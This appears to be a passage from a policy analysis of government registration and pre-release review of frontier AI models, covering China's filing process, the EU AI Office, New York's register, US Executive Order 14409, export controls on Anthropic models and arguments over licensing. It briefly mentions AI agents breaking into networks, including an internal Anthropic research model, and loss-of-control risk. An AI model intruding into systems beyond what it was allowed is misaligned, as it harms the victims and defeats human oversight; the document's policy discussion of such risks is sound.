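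The standard also covers training data. A developer may not collect data from a source if a sample shows that more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The developer must then filter the data it collects. When assessors check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, at least 96% should be acceptable. If a model runs on a phone, the phone needs software that reviews the model's answers and keeps safety logs, because the provider cannot monitor the traffic.

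The "GB/T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, not mandatory, and many of the test details are in an appendix "for reference". But the standard expressly supports the filing process, so a developer that ignored it would have trouble getting its filing accepted. Companies that need to pass the filing process, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, helped draft the standard. CSET's translators doubt whether officials can enforce its stricter parts in an industry with such fierce competition and so many new model versions.

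### Is China's filing a licence?

Two scholars quoted by Bit Wise disagree about how closely registration resembles licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang writes that many companies only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that officials treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

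The interviews support Sheehan's account for public chatbots, since officials get access before launch and can block a service they dislike. Zhang's description better fits the ordinary algorithm registry, and perhaps the shorter route for products built on filed models.

Nobody outside the government knows how often officials hold a service back, because the CAC publishes only the services that pass. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country and found that about 45% had completed the process. The rest had not necessarily failed, since research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public. Other developers may have been partway through another round of tests.

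### What a register is good for

A regulator that knows which companies make the most capable models can write to all of them at once. The AI Office did something like this on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, when it sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties. The Office could hardly have asked these questions selectively without knowing which models were in that group. Mätzler's firm acts as the EU representative of some developers, so this is a first-hand account.

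In an emergency, contact details may be more useful than a long report. Suppose a hospital in Albany finds that an AI agent has broken into its network, and the state traces the agent to one of Larkfield's models. If Larkfield has filed a disclosure statement, officials can immediately call a named person at the company, and try two others if that person doesn't answer.

However, a register cannot make companies cooperate. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that larger developers had been hesitant to share information with the AI Office, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The Office presumably already knew how to contact the larger developers, so a register would probably not have helped.

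A public register also helps outsiders. In early 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek surprised foreign observers with a model that matched leading Western ones. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* argues that China's public registration data reveal much about which models and tools Chinese companies are developing. Without these data, investors and foreign governments would have to rely more on company announcements.

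A published list also lets people notice when a model is missing. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers. But a customer who suspects that a developer never notified the Commission about a powerful model has no official list to check, so the Office may miss tips that it could get without any effort.

### Stale entries, costs and political control

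Registry entries go out of date quickly. ChinaTalk notes that the Chinese registry generally doesn't show updates to a model's version, and that entries appear about three months late. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records a change to only one filing, though developers must have updated far more than one of the 1,100-plus services already listed. Under the national standard, developers should repeat their own safety assessment after important updates, but the list doesn't show whether they have.

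Information about companies stays accurate for longer than information about models. Larkfield's address and owners may not change for years, so New York's two-year renewal is probably frequent enough. Entries in the Parliament's planned database would have needed more frequent updates. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after it published the system card for Fable 5.1.

China's register excludes companies' internal use of AI, military research and other work that never reaches the public, and Chinese companies' operations abroad. It would miss an internal research model like the one involved in Anthropic's break-ins. New York's wording is better in this respect because it covers any large developer that develops or operates a frontier model there, even if the model has not been released.

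The burden depends on how much the authority checks. Filling in New York's form should take a company lawyer a few days at most, and the fee will probably be more than the cost of the lawyer's time. A delay of two to five months is far more serious, because a model can lose its lead in that time. Bit Wise suggests that some Chinese companies may respond by concentrating on products for business customers, which face less demanding requirements, or by launching abroad while they wait.

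Registration also creates work for officials. One lawyer said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the thorough review to high-risk models. The number of filed services has since grown more than sixfold.

Critics of registration fear that it leads to licensing, and China's experience gives them some support. China's 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms let a company file up to ten working days after starting a service, and its 2023 rules for generative AI refer to the same procedure in nearly the same words. Yet officials added a second, much stricter process for generative AI that includes testing before launch. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first" and that formal legislation might follow.

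That example is less worrying where officials have narrower powers. New York's office may ask for more information, but its section doesn't let it require a developer to pass a test before filing. In the EU, the scheme shrank during the negotiations. A legislature could still add conditions later, and an existing register would make that easier, but it would have to pass a new law, which companies could openly oppose.

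The fear of censorship is better founded in China. Everyone interviewed for Bit Wise agreed that officials care most about the content a service produces, and the standard's list of risks begins with political content. Officials can control that content because they can withhold acceptance. A list of company names and addresses does not give a government comparable control over a model's answers.

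Even with a simple register, though, officials know whom to pressure. They could call the contact meant for urgent problems, such as a break-in, to complain informally about a chatbot's criticism of the governor. Outsiders could spot such pressure more easily if authorities had to publish their requests to developers and their reasons for holding a service back. The CAC publishes neither the questions its own testers ask nor the names of the services it has not accepted.

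## Does the United States government review models before release?

The government reviews some models before release, but no federal statute requires developers to submit them. In August 2026 it finished a framework for examining the most capable models for up to 30 days if their developers agree. It has kept the framework secret. While officials were still writing it, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI delayed the full release of one of its own models at the government's request. Critics on both the left and the right call this licensing in practice.

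### The 2023 order and voluntary testing

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required developers to report to the government but did not require them to get approval. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to describe the training run, explain how it protected the weights and hand over the results of its red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

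President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting duty ended with it.

Voluntary testing continued. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". In 2025 the Trump administration renamed NIST's testing centre from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing the results or cover every leading developer.

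### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown software flaws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up two things.

The first is a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. The agencies use it to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance what score would make its model covered.

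The second is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. These partners could include banks or utilities that want to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have a similar model.

The review can take up to 30 days, which the order counts back from the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". That date may be earlier than the public release, which press reports often treat as the end of the 30 days. If Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier sections, planned to give Heron to partners on 15 February 2027 and to everyone else on 1 March, the government's access could begin on 16 January. That is more than six weeks before the public release and nine days before Larkfield starts its full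 evaluations for the EU, so officials might examine a version that Larkfield was still changing. According to legal commentary on Mondaq, the administration had considered a 90-day review, which would have made this problem worse.

The order covers only hacking ability. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into networks might never become a covered model, even though the EU and the three states require developers to assess that danger. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to protection against threats such as cyberattacks. NIST now has only a consulting role in designing the benchmark and the framework.

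Section 3(c) rules out using the scheme to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what officials can do under section 3, but section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export controls. Section 5 also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. If the government asked for 45 days with Heron, Larkfield could refuse, but it could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit.

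### The interventions of June and July 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 12 June | Commerce Department imposes export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only |
| 1 July | Anthropic's two models return |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 widely |
| 31 July | Date on the finished framework |
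| 4 August | White House staff go through the framework with companies |
| 1 September | Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sues for the framework and related records |
| 30 October | The government withholds every record it found |

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and American law can treat giving a foreigner access to it inside the United States as an export. In a letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, as Cody (2026) recounts in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The same order would have a similar effect on almost any online service that does not know its users' nationality. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export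 Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former government lawyer, calls this use of export controls "unprecedented".

The administration blamed Anthropic, and a senior official said the company's response to concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5 had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. The department lifted the controls after the company agreed to additional safeguards, and the public could use Fable 5 again on 1 July (Addington, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*). The models had been unavailable for 19 days. Cody argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

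Outsiders can't easily tell how far security concerns explain the decision. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, emphasises this history but concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

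OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, at the government's request, it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default", but thought cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and OpenAI released the model widely the next day. The delay lasted 13 days, while a Chinese filing typically takes two to five months.

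Google announced on 21 July that it had also given the government early access to its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously picked their own early-access partners, but two people told CNBC that by then the administration was dictating which organisations got access. In the same report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

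### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its framework for evaluating AI models on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. On 4 August, staff went through the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

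Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly from people at these meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). A covered model is closed (its weights are not public), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Several officials from across the administration take part. They encouraged companies to submit nearly final models, which would reduce the risk of testing a version that later changes.

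The framework excludes open-weight models, which are the hardest for the government to control once they are public, and does not restrict them after release. A developer could avoid the review by publishing its weights, although a company that makes its money by selling access would give up a lot to do so.

Executive Order 14409 makes the benchmark classified but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted a White House official in August as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" something to everyone. By October the government was giving a different reason for withholding the framework, relying partly on a freedom-of-information exemption for national security secrets and warning that disclosure could cause "grave damage". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing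 Framework* reports that the refusal followed a September agreement with Protect Democracy about producing documents.

The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list, which covers 60 pages:

- **The framework:** seven pages, dated 31 July.
- **A draft executive order on AI security:** seven pages, dated 24 May. The government cites this as its record of the scheme's legal authority.
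- **Messages to AI companies:** 28 records, 46 pages in all, naming partners whom officials had cleared to receive a covered model before release.

The messages run from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview, to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners before they finished the framework and continued afterwards. But the government said the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This fits the order's description of developers and officials choosing partners together, though it does not show how often officials removed a name.

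The administration does not appear to have published the framework by early December. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants it published. Large companies that have read the rules can plan around them, while a smaller developer may not find out whether its next model is covered until it asks. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer would matter to AISI, the British institute that tests American models before release.

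### Is this licensing in practice?

*What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation on the day of OpenAI's limited preview, argued that the order had in fact created an involuntary preapproval system. It added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion. It argued that the government now determines the standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them, and that the controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every other developer.

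That threat could work without any rule requiring a review. Executive Order 14409 would not penalize Larkfield for declining to submit Heron. But if the Commerce Department then ordered Larkfield to cut off foreign nationals, Larkfield might have to withdraw the model from all its customers, as Anthropic did. Waiting up to 30 days would probably cost it less than losing a product already on sale, so Larkfield would have good reason to submit Heron even if no official had threatened it.

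The main legal objection to a licensing scheme is that no statute authorizes it. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the order does not invoke one, and courts would probably block any attempt to require permits without it. This is a strong argument against a formal permit but a weaker one against export controls, which a statute does authorize. A company might persuade a judge that the Commerce Department had misused that statute. But Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks by agreeing to new safeguards, and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer.

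The Center for American Progress calls the controls on Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the order's disclaimer. The controls are hard to reconcile with the administration's promise of a voluntary scheme. But the disclaimer does not legally cover export controls, so neither the Center nor the administration can use it to settle the argument.

What happened to the models is better evidence against the licensing claim. OpenAI agreed to a request, and no public evidence shows that a full release on 26 June would have been illegal. Within three weeks, both companies' models were on general sale, either again or for the first time. The government has published no procedure for refusing a release, and the order gives it no power to keep a model off the market after the 30 days.

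The framework is not a licence, if a licence means a permission without which release is unlawful. The Commerce Department's letter was legally binding, but it banned models that Anthropic had already released. Before release, the government influences developers through requests that they have reason to fear refusing. Both episodes that critics rely on happened before the framework was finished, so they are weak evidence of how it works now. Since then, a developer may have declined a review without consequences, or officials may have delayed a model without announcing it.

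The lack of a refusal procedure also hurts developers. A company applying for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, ask for reasons and appeal, while OpenAI had no published criteria to meet in June. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. He blamed officials for dismissing the risks earlier, which had left them without the experts they needed.

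Informal power is also easier to abuse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that an administration able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions, perhaps including limits on a model's output. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting its Democratic counterpart. Neither group offers evidence that such abuse has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it while the list of partners is secret. The Center accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it wants Congress to grant that power explicitly, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

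Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) mocks the 2026 scheme as more or less the plan Biden's officials worked out in 2023. Both aim to inform the government about a powerful model before its public release. But the 2023 order required developers to report and let them choose their own customers. Participation is voluntary under the 2026 order, though developers that take part give officials the model itself and a say in who receives it first.

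### Attempts to override state laws

The administration has also tried to limit what states can require. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law can override, or "pre-empt", a state law that conflicts with it. A president cannot pre-empt a state law simply by opposing it.

Republican members of Congress tried again to pre-empt state AI laws in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The order called on Congress to pass a national standard, but Morrison Foerster notes that this call was narrower than in the first draft, after opposition from many in Congress, including some Republicans.

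States continued to enact their own laws despite the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois enacted its law the following July.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

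Colorado gave in to federal pressure before a court could settle the legal question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the state's 2024 act on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC objected that it removed many important safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure can therefore lead a state to weaken its law even if the federal government's legal theory is wrong. But the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois still stand.

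### The main bills in Congress

Only Congress could settle most of these questions, and it has not yet passed a law on frontier models. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

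On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill's requirements vary with the developer's size and include model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). These requirements resemble the state duties more than the White House's review, because they rely on developers and auditors to do the testing.

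The bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The main duties in California, New York and Illinois fall within these areas. New York's register of companies and their owners might fall outside them, because it contains no information about risk. The bill would not affect general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for children or states' own purchasing.

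Trahan now wants weaker pre-emption. In November she proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that state laws would survive if they protected people more. This would be hard to apply. Suppose federal law required an audit every two years by a government-approved auditor, while a state required one every year by an auditor the developer chose. The federal audits might be more independent, though less frequent, so a court or agency would have to decide whether the state's rule was "more protective".

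Other bills address government control more directly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. The Service also mentions a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that covers security testing. The Center for American Progress describes the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act as early attempts to address some of the problems it identifies.

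*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Bills that have not become law lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House, which improves the prospects for Trahan's version there. Any bill would still have to pass the Senate and either get the president's signature or win enough votes to override a veto.

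## Should release require government permission?

The case for requiring permission is strongest for open-weight models with dangerous abilities, because nobody can recall them after release, and weaker for models that developers keep on their own servers. In both cases, the argument assumes that officials can tell dangerous models from safe ones, and that assumption is the hardest part to defend. No law in the EU or the United States requires official approval before release, but China's filing process comes close for public chatbots.

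*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) made an early academic case for regulation. Some of its two dozen authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper noted that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards can fail after release, and that models spread quickly through copying, theft and open publication. It proposed safety standards, registration and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. But it supported licensing only for the riskiest activities and said it might be excessive for the models of 2023.

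The argument for licensing has four premises: some models could cause severe harm, release can be irreversible, developers do not bear the full cost of the harm, and a regulator can identify dangerous models in time.

### Some models could cause severe harm

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defends open models and argues that only "marginal risk" should count, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and other tools. The paper found that most earlier studies of misuse had not measured this risk.

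Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. We would then expect one success a century. If a model raised each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, we would expect one a decade. That increase is the reason to regulate the model, even if every fact it supplies is already in a library.

The evidence of marginal risk is stronger now than in 2024 because of the 2026 break-ins and Anthropic's tentative conclusion that Fable 5.1 had reached CB-1, the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

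Marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing models already pose, is an awkward test for a licensing authority. Once one model with a dangerous ability is on sale, a second adds little risk, so every later developer could truthfully say that its release would change almost nothing. The authority would have to be especially strict with the first such model or assess similar models together.

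### Release can be irreversible

A developer can withdraw a model that it hosts, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it shut down two models for all customers. This can stop further harm, though it cannot undo harm that has already happened. The developer of an open-weight model cannot undo past harm or stop further harm.

A longer delay is worth accepting when a developer can't withdraw a model after release. Suppose a 60-day review of Heron, a model from the fictional developer Larkfield, would cost society $5 million a day in lost benefits, or $300 million in total. If Heron were open-weight and could cause $30 billion in harm, the review would be worthwhile if it had more than a 1% chance of preventing that harm. If Larkfield hosted Heron and could withdraw it after $1 billion in harm, the review would need more than a 30% chance of preventing the harm.

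Some defenders of open models think such calculations leave out the danger of keeping models closed. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, which might abuse it. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and let many people study models and build defences. A concentration of power can also be hard to reverse. But Howard's argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because a model may help an attacker long before anyone has a vaccine.

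A practical objection is that developers can publish weights from another country. The British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that Chinese developers are producing more open-weight models, which are hard to control once released. A British licensing requirement could bind companies that sell products built on these models, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading one. The main producing countries would all need similar rules to prevent that.

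### Developers do not bear the full cost

A company can lose no more than it owns. If Larkfield were worth $10 billion and Heron caused $100 billion in damage, the victims or taxpayers would bear at least nine-tenths of the cost. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that delays a release may lose customers to one that does not.

Developers lean towards release, but a licensing authority would probably lean towards delay, because officials do not bear all the consequences of their decisions either. They will probably face an inquiry if they approve a model that then helps an attacker, but if they delay a model that would have helped researchers find a drug, the patients who would have benefited may never know. Economists have long criticised drug regulators as too cautious for this reason. Deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce the problem but probably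 not remove it.

### A regulator can tell dangerous models from safe ones in time

Tests can miss dangerous abilities and also raise false alarms. Suppose officials review 100 models, two of them dangerous, with tests that flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. On average, they would flag about 11 models, nearly ten of them safe. If the errors were independent, the officials would also have a 36% chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous models.

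If a test flags a model, officials could require more tests or restrict access, so a false alarm need not keep a safe model off the market. Developers also rely on these imperfect tests when they decide whether to release a model, and they have money at stake. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the state of the science. He sees "many huge problems" with letting a government block models, but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks for the public.

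Officials would need enough staff and expertise to judge whether a model should be released. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, contrasted the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year with the AI Security Institute's £80 million, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The institute can test models without matching the industry's spending, but it needs people whom the industry also wants to hire.

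Another difficulty is that a review may take longer than the gap between models. If a review of Fable 5.1 had taken 90 days, officials would still have been examining it when Fable 5.2 was ready.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to favour transparency laws over approval. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. He also accepts an argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. By 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

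*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a limit on AI systems improving their successors, and control of the overall pace of AI development. Government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

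Lifland also suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The wait would not delay public release, so customers could be using Heron while Larkfield was still forbidden to use it to develop Heron's successor. He projects, with high uncertainty, that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and he recommends a longer one.

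David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to their own advantage. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but the many businesses making small custom models cannot. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports this criticism alongside Amodei's view that only a legal mandate can make every company comply.

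Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large companies. A review costing $10 million would take 0.5% of Larkfield's $2 billion in annual revenue, but half the funds of a start-up that had raised $20 million. Whether the start-up would have to pay depends on the law's scope. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei limits mandatory testing to models above a computing threshold. Most small custom models would fall below it, unless lawmakers also counted the computation used to train the models they were built from.

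Like the existing computing thresholds, that exemption would miss small but dangerous models. Covering them would impose the costs Sacks describes on many more companies. A new competitor that grew large enough to cross the threshold would still have to wait for approval while established companies were already selling.

Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had previously led to accusations of regulatory capture. Anthropic might well benefit from rules that resemble its existing practices. That is a reason to have independent people write the tests and set the fees, but it does not show that the tests are unnecessary.

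### What carries over from medicines and aircraft

Like Amodei, Metreweli has compared AI testing with safety assessment in aviation. She also compared it with safety assessment for medicines. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in September that AI may eventually need a regime like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

Two features of drug approval would suit AI well. A drug company must produce evidence before it sells a new medicine, and people outside the company judge that evidence. The company also starts with small trials and gives the drug to more people as the evidence improves. AI developers do something similar when they give a model to selected partners first.

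Aviation's safety tests are harder to copy for AI models. Aircraft designers must show that a failure likely to destroy the plane is "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. They can estimate this from the failure rates of known parts, but nobody has comparable rates for the ways a language model might go wrong.

Medicines and aircraft also change slowly. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. An airliner may stay in production for decades, and its maker needs approval for significant design changes. A similar rule for AI would have to specify which updates needed a new review, or developers might postpone even updates that made a model safer.

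A regulator approves a medicine for a stated condition, whereas Heron has no single use. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, which narrows the difference, but they choose each patient and can watch for side effects. Larkfield, by contrast, may never learn what a customer did with Heron's answer.

Aviation also shows the risk of relying on private evaluators. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a US House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA's oversight had failed. Amodei would allow private organisations to test models if the government authorised and inspected them. These organisations would need to be independent of the developer, and the government would need enough expertise to recognise a poor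 test.

### India's withdrawn advisory

In an advisory on 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. The ministry defined neither term and did not explain how to apply. Almost any language model is unreliable in some respect, so a cautious company could have read the advisory as covering all language models.

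Start-ups and investors objected. Within days Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister in the department, said the requirement applied to large platforms, not start-ups, although the advisory did not distinguish between them. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept the instruction for platforms to label unreliable models.

The episode shows how quickly support for requiring permission can collapse when companies cannot tell whether they need it or how to get it. It is poor evidence about whether licensing works, since India never operated a licensing system.

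### Britain's rejection of mandatory testing

Britain considered a milder measure than a licence. On 5 December 2026 Metreweli called for independent researchers to test advanced models, including open-weight ones, before release. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected making such testing a legal duty. He said the difficulty would come if Britain legislated and then "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He argued that no country could pass such a law alone, because the AI race is largely between the United States and China.

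He also said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). That is true, but supporters of testing need only show that a law would reduce the risks by enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

The argument about access is stronger. Britain is a fairly small market, and it needs advanced models partly to defend itself against attackers who use them. Constantin adds that officials fear a new regulator could make the AI Security Institute lose its early access to American models.

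Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU's experience partly supports him, because most developers of the most capable models have signed its Code instead of leaving the market. But the EU has more than six times Britain's population, and it does not make developers wait for approval.

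The institute's current access is also less secure than Reynolds suggests. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, and listed the lack of statutory powers among ten gaps in British law. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the institute.

The government has not ruled out all regulation. Kanishka Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Byrne in a September letter that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". It now hopes to agree international safeguards during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Business Quarter reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has left open introducing protections before those talks finish.

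Governments accept much of one another's aircraft certification work, so a manufacturer need not repeat every test in every market. A similar arrangement for AI could reduce the burden of regulation by several countries. If Britain accepted sound evaluations from the EU or the United States, its own requirement would give developers less reason to avoid the British market.

### Options short of a licence

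The main alternatives differ in what happens when officials are slow or undecided:

| Option | What Larkfield must do before releasing Heron | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apply and wait for approval | Heron stays off the market |
| Fixed waiting period | Submit its evidence and wait, for example, 60 days | Larkfield may release Heron on day 61 |
| Power to block in defined cases | Meet the ordinary testing duties | Larkfield may release Heron when it is ready |
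| Liability without approval | Take the care that a court would later expect | Larkfield may release Heron, and victims may sue |

Under American law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it. The authorities can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they need a court order to block the deal. A similar waiting period for AI would give officials time to examine a model without letting them delay it indefinitely. It would also delay safe models, and if officials had no power to object, they could only try to persuade the developer.

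A power to block releases would affect fewer of them than a permission requirement. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* confines this power to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He wants safeguards against political favouritism, so officials could not lawfully block a chatbot because it criticised them. The bank run described earlier would probably fall outside these risks. For open-weight models, officials would also need advance notice, since an order to stop does little once people have downloaded the weights. A short waiting period for those models and a power to block them would cover the cases where permission matters most.

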